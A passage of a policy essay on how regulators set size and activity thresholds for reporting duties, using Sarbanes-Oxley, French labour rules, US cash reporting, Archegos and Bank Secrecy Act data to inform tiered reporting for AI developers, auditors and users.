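The regulator has to judge the fuller report by what it adds to the basic one. For the $1 billion fund, full reporting would prevent $300,000 of losses and cost $260,000, a net gain of $40,000, compared with $140,000 from the basic report alone. Bradford makes a similar point in criticising the legal scholar Richard Pierce, who had argued that a rule is good if its benefits exceed its costs. Bradford's objection is that the same rule with an exemption might do better.

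The calculation so far leaves out two costs. If the filer's costs also grow with its exposure, Bradford subtracts that rate of growth from *b*. With an extra cost of 0.005% of exposure, the $300 million threshold rises to $400 million. Bradford (2004) argues in a companion article that exemptions also have costs, because firms have to find out whether they are exempt and officials have to enforce the limit. If this costs $10,000 for each exempt fund, the original $300 million threshold falls to $250 million.

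*b* is the least certain number. If the basic report prevents only 0.01% of exposure, its threshold doubles to $600 million. Accountants can at least study past errors and frauds, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. An estimate of *b* for an AI risk report could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, which would make the threshold wrong by the same factor.

Ge and colleagues attempted this kind of accounting for the Sarbanes-Oxley exemption. They estimated that it saved companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014, but that companies that misreported their controls lost $719 million in operating performance because they did not fix the weaknesses. On these figures, the exemption cost more than it saved, even without counting the $935 million delayed fall in market value. Some of that fall was probably a transfer from people who overpaid for the shares to people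 who sold before the price fell.

This is good evidence against assuming that an exemption saves money overall. But the savings figure counts only audit fees, not the staff time companies spend on an audit. The totals also can't show where the threshold should be, since the exemption could be right for a company with $5 million of public shares but wrong for one with $70 million.

### Harm, trust and access

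The usual reason for placing large traders and AI developers in a higher tier is that their own activity could cause great harm. Their size is a reasonable, if imperfect, proxy for that risk.

An auditor belongs in a higher tier because other people rely on what it reports. If it approves a faulty system, its clients' customers may take risks they would otherwise have avoided. The auditor's size is a poor guide to this danger. A ten-person firm that approves a diagnostic system for 200 hospitals has more depending on its judgment than a much larger firm that checks shopping chatbots. Under the rule above, an auditor's exposure would be the amount at stake for everyone who relies on its reports. California's registration duty for AI auditors fits this reasoning because it has no minimum firm size.

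Users of restricted AI models may belong in a higher tier because they have privileged access to something dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model could help someone cause a $1 billion disaster, and that each user's report reduces the chance of this by one in 100,000. Each report then prevents an expected loss of $10,000. If a report costs $2,000 to write and read, it is worth requiring whether the user is a graduate student working alone or a company with 50,000 employees.

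A user's size doesn't affect this calculation, because the harm depends on what the model makes possible, and one person may be enough to misuse it. Bradford's argument for exempting small firms assumes that the benefit of regulating a firm shrinks towards zero as the firm does. That assumption makes sense for a sale of securities, since investors can't lose more than $100 on a $100 offering, but not for access to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

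Size can still affect the probability of misuse. A large company has more employees who could abuse their access, but it is also more likely to have a security team watching them. A regulator could reasonably ask large and small users for different details, but would have no reason to exempt the small ones. It would do better to set the tier by what the model can do and which safeguards the provider has removed. If anyone can download an equally capable model, access is no longer privileged and reporting prevents very little misuse. Reporting duties also raise a privacy objection, which is stronger for individuals than for large companies.

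### Objections to tiers

Pierce argued that small businesses cause a disproportionate amount of the wrongdoing that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford replied that this would justify lowering the size threshold, not removing it. In one version of Pierce's view, the benefit of regulating a firm grows with the square root of its size, so regulating a firm one-hundredth as large as another brings one-tenth of the benefit. Even then, regulating a sufficiently small firm would cost more than the harm it could do.

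Basing reporting duties on size works for ordinary business activity, but it fails if a tiny actor can cause a catastrophe. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating only the largest AI companies may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the best ones. They admit they have no very good answer to how governments should regulate the rest, but they suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help whoever the attacker was. Size tiers would also need to be combined with duties based on what an actor has access to.

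Sometimes another characteristic is a better warning sign than size. In SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, reproduced by GAO, being young looks more worrying than being small. The figures cover companies that had to make material corrections to their accounts. The average annual rate was 4.0% for "emerging growth companies", which are generally young, 2.5% for other companies exempt from the auditor's report, and 2.7% for slightly larger companies that needed the report.

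Some critics object to differential treatment itself. *In Praise of Big Business* (2012), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that policy should be "size agnostic" and stresses that large companies pay higher wages and do more research. This is a good argument against favouring small businesses for their own sake, but a weaker one against a duty that tracks potential harm, since a company can be both productive and dangerous. Uniform duties can also burden small firms proportionally more. A $45,000 filing cost is 0.45% of a $10 million fund and 0.0045% of a $1 billion fund.

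The unfairness is most obvious at the threshold. In the invented example, a fund with $301 million of exposure must spend $45,000 on a report, while one with $299 million spends nothing. Society loses little if the regulator puts either fund on the wrong side, because the report's benefits and costs differ by only $200. But the larger fund can still fairly complain about paying $45,000 for being slightly bigger. A short basic report would reduce the problem, as would phasing in the requirements as exposure grows.

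Compliance may also protect established companies from competition. Chambers and McLaughlin, economists affiliated with the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, found that growth in an industry's regulation harmed small firms but had no significant association with the number of large ones. Their results concern regulation in general, but they support giving small firms lighter duties. However, *Regulation and small business*, an article by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, points out that tiers can also discourage small firms from growing.

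Bradford argues that a small firm that cannot afford to comply should close if the regulation prevents more harm than it costs, including the lost value of what the firm would have produced. This is right but incomplete, because the costs should also include the loss of a competitor, which is hard to value in an industry with few leading companies.

For many growing companies, the cost of entering a higher tier is modest. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its Sarbanes-Oxley exemption. The burden is heavier for valuable companies with little income. One biotechnology company expected its audit fees to rise from $500,000 to $1 million, with another $400,000 in internal costs. In 2020, the SEC responded by exempting companies with less than $100 million in annual revenue unless their public shares were worth at least $700 million.

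California similarly lets new AI developers file only the shorter report until their revenue passes $500 million. But a new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model as dangerous as any of its rivals' and still file only the shorter report.

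## How are thresholds set, and how do people respond to them?

Because California's test is based on revenue, a well-funded laboratory with few sales can file the shorter report. If lawmakers had counted research spending instead, the laboratory would probably have to file the full report.

Lawmakers make several choices like this when they write a threshold, and people who want to avoid reporting look closely at those choices. Some stay below the threshold, while others misstate their size or take the same risk in a form that the rule does not count.

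### What to measure

Regulators want a measure that tracks the danger and that filers cannot easily manipulate, but these aims often conflict. The internal-control rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act use "public float", the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Float is a fair guide to how much investors could lose, but a company can reduce it by buying back shares or by announcing bad news shortly before the measurement date. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, consider revenue much harder to manipulate. However, a revenue threshold can miss a dangerous company, as California's may.

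How a threshold's quantity is defined can matter as much as the quantity itself. In France, many duties begin when a firm has 50 employees, but the law counts employees in several ways. Tax returns use the average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter, while labour law uses full-time equivalents. A firm with 60 half-time workers therefore has 60 employees on its tax return and 30 under labour law.

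### The level and the two errors

A threshold can catch harmless actors or miss dangerous ones. Raising it reduces the first error and increases the second. Suppose that 20 traders in a market could seriously disrupt it, and that the regulator somehow knows how many traders of each kind would have to report at three different levels. The numbers are invented:

| Daily trading threshold | Traders who must report | Harmless traders caught | Dangerous traders missed |
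|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 300 | 281 | 1 |
| $50 million | 120 | 104 | 4 |
| $100 million | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Raising the threshold from $20 million to $50 million exempts 177 harmless traders from reporting, but also three dangerous ones. Raising it again to $100 million exempts only 74 more harmless traders and another six dangerous ones. If each report costs $5,000, the first increase saves $900,000, or $300,000 per additional dangerous trader missed, while the second saves $400,000, or about $67,000 per additional dangerous trader missed. If missing a dangerous trader costs society $150,000 on average, $50 million is the best of the three thresholds.

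Real regulators can't fill in the last column, because they usually learn which actors were dangerous only after the harm has happened. They tend to set the threshold at a round number or a small share of the market instead, as the SEC did for large traders.

A better proxy can reduce both errors. If the regulator in the example also knew how much each trader had borrowed, it could exempt some large but cautious traders and catch smaller ones with heavy debts. However, it would then have to measure and check borrowing as well as size.

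### When to measure, and what to add together

The SEC determines a company's public float on one day a year, the last business day of its second fiscal quarter. A single date is easy to check, but companies can easily prepare for it. Using a longer window makes manipulation harder but delays the duties for growing firms. Until 2019, a French firm took on the labour-law duties only after it had exceeded 50 employees for at least 12 months in the previous three years, and it then had another year to comply. A 2019 reform lengthened the window for many duties to five consecutive years, so a firm can now be well above the threshold for years before they apply.

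The regulator also has to decide which transactions to add together. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several transactions in one day are for the same person, it adds up the deposits and withdrawals separately. A customer who deposits $6,000 and then another $5,000 that day triggers a report, but one who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $5,000 does not. The SEC's large-trader rule, by contrast, adds purchases and sales together. A bank does not count the customer's deposits at other banks.

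### Who can change the threshold, and how actors leave

Inflation lowers the real value of any threshold that lawmakers set in dollars and then leave alone. US banks must keep and pass on certain information about money transfers of $3,000 or more, under a rule that took its present form in 1995. Gayed (2026) calculates in *Regulators Dropped the $250 Transfer Rule* that $3,000 today is worth only $1,359 in 1995 money, so inflation has cut the threshold by more than half without anyone proposing it. Regulators did propose a much larger cut, to $250, for transfers across US borders. Keely (2026) reported in *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* that they withdrew the six-year-old plan in November 2026.

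A threshold set in statute is secure but slow to change, while an agency can act faster. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) can set special reporting rules for part of the country for up to 180 days at a time. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes one such order, which lowers the cash reporting threshold to $1,000 for businesses such as cheque cashers in parts of Texas and New Mexico until March 1, 2027. The previous order also covered parts of Arizona and California, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Issues Expanded Southwest Border Geographic Targeting Order* (2026). But each new order can require businesses to change their procedures, and some have sued and won injunctions that exempt them for now.

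Exit rules can affect the behaviour of companies that haven't yet entered a tier. At first, a company that crossed the $75 million line could return to the lower tier only if both its revenue and its float stayed below $25 million for two consecutive years. In December 2005, the SEC let companies leave as soon as their float fell below $50 million. Setting the exit threshold below the entry threshold stops a company near the line from changing status whenever its share price moves. It also makes crossing the line harder to reverse, which gives companies just below it another reason to stay there.

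One-off costs have a similar effect. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) models the French rules as a sunk cost that a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees, plus a payroll tax for as long as it operates above that size. A firm that has paid the sunk cost can't recover it by shrinking.

### Single thresholds, double tests and designation

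With a single threshold, firms can usually tell whether they have to report, and officials have little to argue about. It also gives everyone one number to stay under if they want to avoid reporting.

A two-part test can require an actor to meet either condition or both. Traders must file Form 13H if they meet either condition, so the second condition brings in more traders. California's rule covers only developers that meet both conditions, so the second one excludes some of them. Requiring both conditions for an exemption has the opposite effect, because fewer actors are exempt and more stay covered. From 1992 to 2008, a US company could use the SEC's shorter forms for small businesses if its float and revenue were both below $25 million. A company with $10 million of float and $200 million in sales had to use the full forms.

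A regulator can designate companies one by one rather than rely on numbers alone. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, and let it place financial companies other than banks under Federal Reserve supervision. For several years, the council used thresholds to choose which companies to examine individually. A company had to have at least $50 billion in assets and meet one of five other tests, such as having $20 billion of debt.

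The council designated four companies: AIG, GE Capital, MetLife and Prudential. MetLife persuaded a federal judge to cancel its designation in 2016. GE Capital sold much of its business and lost its designation the same year, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other two. The council can designate a dangerous company that no formula would catch, and designation is harder to evade by staying just under a number. But the council spent years on four companies, which makes the method unsuitable for a tier with hundreds of members. Designation works better as a supplement to a threshold, and the European Union's AI Act uses it alongside a computing threshold.

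### Do companies stay small to avoid a duty?

The $75 million threshold in the Sarbanes-Oxley rules is a useful test because researchers can compare companies' behaviour before and after it appeared. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, compared exempt companies with companies worth no more than $150 million that had already entered the higher tier. These higher-tier companies could leave the tier only by becoming very small, so they had little reason to manage their float. The study measured the gap between the two groups from June 2003 to December 2005, then subtracted the gap from 1999 to 2001, before the Act, to remove any differences that had existed all along.

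In a 2008 draft covering 6,946 company-years, Gao and colleagues estimated that the rules made an exempt company 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below $75 million a year later. The exempt companies invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. They also announced more bad news and reported lower earnings in the quarter that ended on the measurement date. The researchers could not tell whether managers were trying to save shareholders money or to avoid scrutiny of themselves.

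Avoidance makes it harder to measure what a rule costs, because companies just below a threshold may have chosen to be there. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) dealt with this by predicting which side of the line companies would be on in 2004 from their float in 2002, before they could have adjusted it to the new rule. Among the 301 companies in the sample, the rule made reported earnings more conservative, but it raised audit fees by 98% and reduced the market value of small firms.

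Ewens and colleagues used companies' avoidance of the rule to estimate the cost of complying with it. Suppose that, without the rule, there would be ten companies for every $1 million of float above $75 million. If 200 more companies than expected have floats below $75 million, they would otherwise have had floats between $75 million and $95 million. For the largest of them, which would have had a float of $95 million, shrinking costs about as much as complying, so an estimate of the cost of shrinking also gives the cost of complying.

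The study's own estimate for the $75 million line was about $95 million. Because share prices move, companies don't cluster sharply just under the line, so the researchers compared the whole distribution of companies with the distribution in years without the rule. They found that companies shrank their float mainly by replacing shares with debt. For the company at $95 million, this raised debt's share of its financing by 10.8 percentage points. Using earlier research on the cost of excess debt, Ewens and colleagues calculated in their 2022 draft that complying must have cost it about $122,000 a year.

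Ewens and colleagues found the same clustering of companies, known as bunching, at two other thresholds, $25 million and $700 million, which triggered different disclosure or control rules. None of the three thresholds showed bunching in years when the rules did not apply. In the 2024 published version, they estimated the lasting cost of the rules at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the thresholds. For the median US public company, they estimated 4.3%, or between 2.1% and 6.3% under other assumptions. This larger figure is less certain because it extends results from companies near the thresholds to those far from them. All these estimates subtract benefits to the company, such as cheaper borrowing, but leave out benefits to investors and the public.

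Gao and colleagues found that exempt companies cut investment, while Ewens and colleagues found no significant change. The difference matters because swapping shares for debt does far less economic harm than abandoning a useful project. Half the exempt companies in Gao and colleagues' study had floats below $24.8 million, far below the threshold. Ewens and colleagues compared companies just above and just below each threshold, which is a more direct test, although their small sample could have missed a real effect.

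Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, found only modest avoidance in public float figures from annual reports for 1993 to 2015. After the Act, a smooth distribution would have put 1,121 observations between $66 million and $75 million. There were 151 more than that, an excess of about 13%. Nearly all the excess came before 2010, the year Congress made the exemption from the auditor's report permanent. That change should have made staying below the threshold more valuable. The most natural explanation for the drop in bunching is that the duty had become less burdensome, but Dharmapala warns that little bunching can also mean that companies find their float hard to control.

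These results can be reconciled because Ewens and colleagues studied the $75 million line only from 2003 to 2007, and only among companies that had been below it the year before. Avoidance was likely to be greatest in that period and among those companies. Some companies did avoid crossing a sharp line that triggered an expensive duty, at least for a while. None of this evidence shows that companies would do the same to avoid filing a short form.

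Companies can also use vague definitions to lower the figures they report. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by Gao of 716 companies, in which those that expected higher compliance costs counted more of their shares as belonging to insiders. This lowered their reported float without anyone buying or selling shares.

### Why do so many French firms report 49 employees?

French firms with 50 or more employees must create a works council, through which employers consult staff, and give it a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. They also need a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other duties. In tax records, far more firms have 49 employees than 50.

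In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2012, revised 2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used records for 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of the duties that French firms take on at 50 employees. The number of firms normally falls with size in a regular pattern called a power law. In France, this pattern breaks around the threshold, with more firms than expected just below it, a sharp dip just above it, and fewer than expected at every larger size. A one-off cost could explain the changes near the threshold but not the lasting shortfall among larger firms, so they concluded that the duties cost firms more for every worker they employ.

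"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution: Evidence from France" estimates that the cost of French labour laws that apply to firms with 50 or more employees is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. If wages could fall freely, France would lose 1.3% of GDP. With French wages as rigid as they are, the loss would be 3.4%, mainly because fewer people would have jobs.

Many of the firms, however, had more employees than they declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated firms' sizes from payroll records, which are harder to falsify because employers face heavy fines for errors. The spike at 49 employees disappeared. The share of firms that declared too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% around the threshold.

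Firms could do this because the number on the tax return did not affect their tax, and inspectors largely ignored it. It was often the only figure staff and unions could see, so in practice many firms faced the duties only if they declared a size above 49. Among firms whose declared size rose above 49, the share with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60%.

Misreporting weakens the claim that the threshold cost France 3.4% of GDP, since a firm that lies about its size avoids the duties without giving up any growth. Garicano and colleagues reply that their estimates hold up in payroll data, because they depend mostly on the shortfall of larger firms rather than the spike at 49 employees. But their model assumes that firms above the threshold comply, and Askenazy and colleagues show that many did not, so the estimate is probably too high.

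For a regulator, misreporting is in some ways worse than a firm limiting its growth to stay below a threshold, because a firm that stays at 49 employees really is as small as it claims. The French case suggests basing a threshold on figures that the actor must get right for another reason, such as paying social security contributions for its staff.

### Cash, structuring and inflation

The $10,000 threshold for cash reports dates from 1972. A customer can try to avoid a report by making several smaller deposits, which is known as structuring. In 1988, a gambler named Waldemar Ratzlaf took $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay part of a debt. The casino told him that it would have to report the payment, then provided a limousine and an employee to go with him. He rode from bank to bank buying cashier's cheques, each for less than $10,000.

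Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, whether or not the money came from another crime. Ratzlaf was convicted, but in 1994 the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors had to prove he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within months. Prosecutors now have to prove that the person knew about the reporting rule and split the money to avoid it. The maximum sentence is normally five years in prison, or ten in more serious cases.

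This closes a loophole, but it can punish people who have committed no other crime. A restaurant owner might keep deposits below $10,000 just to avoid paperwork. In 2017, the inspector general for the US tax agency reviewed a sample of the agency's seizures in structuring cases and found that about nine in ten involved money from legal sources. The agency had already stopped most such seizures in 2014, and Congress limited them by law in 2019.

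Because the threshold has stayed at $10,000, inflation has brought many more ordinary transactions within the rule. Consumer prices were about 3.65 times as high in 1995 as in 1972 and, going by Gayed's figures for the transfer rule, have since risen by a further factor of about 2.2. That is about an eightfold rise in total, so the original $10,000 would be about $80,000 today.

Bills in Congress would reverse part of this. The Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act, introduced in the House in March 2025, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. The STREAMLINE Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, has the same main provisions. Fully adjusting the threshold for past inflation would raise it to more than $60,000.

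The Treasury may act first, since it set the threshold by regulation. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering raising the threshold, then still $10,000, and also basing it on how long a bank had known the customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026). Considering a customer's history could spare long-established shops from reports without exempting every new customer with $25,000. It would also make old accounts more valuable to criminals, who could buy a dormant business to get one.

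How much investigators would lose from a higher threshold depends on how often they use the reports.

### How Archegos stayed out of sight

Archegos Capital Management was the family office of the investor Bill Hwang, a firm that invests one family's money. Between March 2020 and March 2021, its value grew from about $1.5 billion to more than $36 billion, and its exposure to the market reached $160 billion. When several of its main investments fell in price, it could not meet its banks' demands for more collateral. The banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

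Archegos held most of this exposure through total return swaps. In such a contract, a bank pays the investor any gain on a share, and the investor pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. If a fund takes out a swap on a million shares at $50, the bank owes it $10 million if the price rises to $60, and the fund owes the bank the same amount if the price falls to $40. The fund gains and loses as if it owned the shares, without ever buying them. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so it appears in the records as the owner.

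Four US disclosures might seem to apply to an investor of this size:

| Disclosure | Who files it | Why it did not reveal the swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 13D or 13G | Owners of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | A swap settled in cash normally gives the investor no right to vote or sell the shares |
| Form 13F | Managers with discretion over $100 million of listed shares | The form does not cover these swaps |
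| Form PF | Registered advisers to private funds | The law does not treat a family office as an investment adviser |
| Form 13H | Large traders in listed shares and options | Swaps do not count, and the form does not list positions |

Only Form PF exempted Archegos because it was a family office. A family office must file Form 13F if it directly holds enough listed shares, and its own share trades can make it a large trader. But complete and honest filings under either rule would have left out Archegos's swaps.

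Under the 5% rule's anti-evasion clause, a person who uses a contract as part of a plan to avoid disclosure can count as an owner. In 2008, a federal judge applied the clause to TCI, a hedge fund with large swap positions in the railway company CSX. The appeals court judges could not agree on when swaps should count as ownership. The clause therefore gave regulators an argument against hidden positions they had already discovered, but little help in finding them.

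Congress ordered swap reporting in 2010, but the SEC's rules did not require firms to start reporting swaps on individual shares until November 2021, more than seven months after Archegos collapsed. Each bank knew about its own contracts with Archegos but had to rely on Archegos for information about the firm's other positions. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, after prosecutors argued that the firm had lied to its banks about its positions. In December 2021, the SEC proposed public reports on large swap positions, which would have provided much of the missing information, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

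### What would make thresholds harder to avoid?

Archegos would have exceeded almost any threshold that counted everything giving an investor the same exposure as owning shares. To apply such a threshold, somebody would have to add up each investor's shares and swaps, including contracts held at different banks. Regulators would have to decide how to convert each kind of contract into an equivalent number of shares, and banks that hold offsetting positions for their customers might look far riskier than they are. The expense of this is easier to justify for a few hundred very large investors than for everybody who owns a swap.

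An anti-evasion clause is easier to write because lawmakers don't have to predict every trick. If the clause depends on the person's purpose, investigators must prove intent, but a clause that ignores purpose can catch people who arranged their affairs for innocent reasons. The history of structuring suggests limiting the heaviest penalties to people who are also hiding something else.

Splitting a duty across several thresholds reduces the reward for staying just below any one of them. Suppose, as Ewens and colleagues do, that the cost of shrinking rises with the square of the amount, and that a single threshold makes companies shrink by up to $20 million. If a regulator splits the duty into three equal parts, each with its own threshold, companies would shrink by up to about $11.5 million at each one. If the same number of companies are near each threshold, more companies would shrink in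 total, but by smaller amounts, and their combined cost of shrinking would fall by about 42%. But everyone would have to watch three thresholds instead of one.

Indexing a threshold to consumer prices stops inflation from drawing in more people every year. In 2025, Congress raised the threshold at which US businesses report many payments to contractors from $600 to $2,000 and indexed it for later years. Businesses have to update their software whenever the figure changes, which is a good reason to adjust it every few years and round it. Indexing also preserves any mistake in the original level. Consumer prices may be the wrong index for some thresholds, and it might be better to tie a share-trading threshold to the total volume of the market. A computing threshold can become too high even without inflation, as developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

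Scheduled reviews can correct a threshold that is set at the wrong level or based on a bad proxy. In 2010, Congress told the SEC to study whether to ease the Sarbanes-Oxley audit duty for companies with a public float between $75 million and $250 million (Posner, 2011, *SEC Study of SOX 404(b) and Issuers with Public Float*). The SEC's staff published the study the following year and recommended keeping the duty. Reviews take officials' time and give affected companies a regular chance to lobby for a higher threshold.

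Threshold reviews also depend on someone carrying them out. PYMNTS reported in September 2026 that the Treasury was five years late with a report it owed Congress on its thresholds. FinCEN's border orders avoid this problem because they expire unless the agency renews them. Expiry would be riskier for a permanent reporting system, since a missed renewal deadline could leave the regulator with no reports.

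## Do regulators use the reports they collect?

An expiry date at least makes officials decide whether they still want the reports. Under a permanent duty, an agency can collect forms for decades without finding out who reads them. The best-measured example is the reports that US banks file on cash and suspicious transactions. Investigators never open most of the cash reports, but they constantly search the whole collection, so people disagree about whether the system works.

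### What would count as use?

Regulators may use reports to detect misconduct, to reconstruct a crisis (as the SEC hoped to do with Form 13H) or to choose which firms to inspect. Reporting may also deter misconduct, if people behave better because the regulator knows who they are.

Each use needs its own measure. The number of cases that began with a report is a reasonable measure of detection, but a poor one for records kept for a market crash, which might sit unread for nine years and justify their cost in the tenth. Deterrence is the hardest to measure, because deterred crimes leave no cases to count. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate that criminals launder between $800 billion and $2 trillion a year worldwide. That range is too wide to show whether reporting had reduced laundering by 10%.

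### How often do investigators open bank reports?

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks and some other businesses must report cash transactions above $10,000 and any activity they find suspicious. In the 2025 fiscal year, they filed 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, or about 72,000 a day combined, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

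GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that, from fiscal years 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of that period's 167 million cash reports through FinCEN's search portal. Some agencies also copy the data into their own systems. Counting both the portal and these systems, GAO found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports in 2023 alone.

These figures can overstate or understate how many reports investigators read. An investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them, and can also read a report's main details on the results screen without leaving a record.

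Investigators nevertheless value the reports. From a survey of agencies with direct access, GAO estimated that 96% had used cash reports in the previous three years and 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. About 47% searched them as a standard step in every case. Investigators look up a suspect to find accounts and associates, so the share of reports that people read is a poor measure of how useful the collection is.

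The survey also suggests that agencies could manage with fewer cash reports. About 90% said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% said this would have been similarly efficient. However, some suspicious activity reports exist only because of the cash rule. Banks report more than 900,000 apparent instances of structuring a year, and officials told GAO that the rule forces criminals into behaviour that is easier to spot. This is plausible evidence that the rule has an indirect benefit, though it comes from the people who use the data.

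Higher thresholds would also reduce the number of reports at the risk of losing useful ones. Doubling the dollar thresholds would have cut cash reports by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018, according to FinCEN figures that GAO published. But in nearly half of the investigations that IRS Criminal Investigation opened in 2025, the main suspect had a cash report for less than $20,000, according to the agency's *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026). Those investigations might still have succeeded without the smaller reports, since many of the suspects probably also had larger cash reports or suspicious activity reports.

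The cost of this reporting is uncertain. GAO studied a small group of banks and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest in 2018, and less than 1% at each of the three largest, according to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. These figures include the cost of checking customers' identities and monitoring their accounts as well as filing reports.

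### Where do the Cato Institute's figures come from?

In 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited the banking rules to argue against broad identity checks on AI users. It said that in one year the rules had cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency. A Cato researcher had given Congress the same figures in May (Anthony (2026), in *Testimony Before the United States House Committee on Financial Services*). These figures work out to about $215 million per investigation.

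The $59 billion comes from Forrester Consulting's *True Cost Of Financial Crime Compliance Study, 2023*. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, paid for the study. Forrester surveyed 160 managers in the United States and Canada, then multiplied the average spending in each country by the number of financial institutions there. About 62% of the respondents worked for institutions with at least $10 billion in assets, but most American banks are far smaller. The study's note on method mentions no correction for this difference. Without one, the total is probably too high.

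The study also covers all work against financial crime, including screening customers against sanctions lists. Dividing $59 billion by the number of reports gives more than $2,000 each, an implausibly high cost for a standard cash form. But Anthony points out that the total leaves out losses to customers whom banks drop because they are expensive to monitor.

The number of reports is sound, since FinCEN's figures for 2025 add up to about 28.7 million. Anthony's description of them as reports by financial institutions on their customers is loose, because about 1.8 million are declarations of foreign accounts, which the account holders normally file themselves.

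The 275 in the title of Anthony's *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026) is an estimate. Anthony assumed that the IRS opened 2,631 criminal investigations in 2025, based on the average of earlier years. It actually opened 2,792, according to IRS Criminal Investigation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The agency's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) puts the share that began with a report at 11.7%, or about 327 investigations. Of these, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report and 9.2% with a cash report. Anthony does not show the calculation, but 2,631 × 11.7% × 89.3% comes to 275, so the estimate seems to count only investigations that began with a suspicious activity report.

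Correcting the number to 327 changes little, because the cost per investigation would still be about $180 million. A bigger problem is that the comparison uses the whole system's costs but only one agency's new cases. In 2025, 464 agencies could search the reports through FinCEN's portal. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with some link to the reports, and reports were connected to 47.6% of its active investigations in one programme against drug trafficking and organised crime. The Department of Homeland Security ran about 290,000 queries in 2024, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

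Counting only new cases also leaves out help with existing ones. In 88.6% of the investigations the IRS opened in 2025, at least one report concerned the main suspect. This figure overstates the benefit, since a report can concern a suspect without helping the investigation. FinCEN's total of 63.9 million searches has the same weakness. Its user survey found that 91% of those who search the data find it valuable, but FinCEN cautions that too few people responded for the results to be reliable.

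Anthony's stronger argument is that if reports mostly help after investigators already suspect someone, investigators could get a warrant for that person's bank records instead, without collecting millions of reports on innocent people. In GAO's survey, 91% of agencies said they could have used bank records in place of cash reports, though only 51% thought this would have been as efficient. Investigators also have to know which bank to ask. FinCEN can ask thousands of institutions at once whether they have a suspect's account, and it did so 1,065 times in 2025, but only a quarter of agencies thought this would work as efficiently as the cash reports. The reports therefore save investigators time. Whether that justifies the intrusion depends on how much one values financial privacy.

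### How can more reports contain less information?

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) formally models how penalties for missing a crime can make reports less useful. The model covers suspicious activity reports, which depend on a bank's judgment.

In the model, which Takáts (2006) set out in an earlier draft, a bank that examines a transaction receives a high or low signal of money laundering, which is sometimes wrong. A short report cannot convey everything the bank knows, so the government learns only whether the bank reported the transaction, and then decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if it proves that an unreported transaction was laundering, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

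Suppose that a bank handles 10,000 transactions, 100 of which are laundering, and that its signal is right 90% of the time. The numbers are invented:

| Signal | Laundering | Legitimate | Chance of laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Low | 10 | 8,910 | 0.1% |

Each report costs the bank $50, and the bank expects a fine for one in ten of the laundering transactions that it fails to report. Its behaviour then depends on the size of the fine:

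1. If the fine is below $6,000, the bank reports nothing, because reporting even a high-signal transaction costs more than the expected fine.
2. Between $6,000 and $446,000, it reports the 1,080 transactions with a high signal. One report in 12 is about laundering.
3. Above $446,000, it reports all 10,000 transactions to be safe. Now only one report in 100 is about laundering.

If investigators have time to examine 500 reports, they will find about 42 cases of laundering with the medium fine and five with the highest, which is no more than they would find by picking 500 transactions at random.

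Takáts recommends lower fines, possibly combined with a fee for each report so that the bank pays for false alarms. In the model, fines should also fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Governments investigate more harmful crimes more thoroughly, which already makes a bank more likely to be caught, and a larger fine as well could push the bank into reporting everything.

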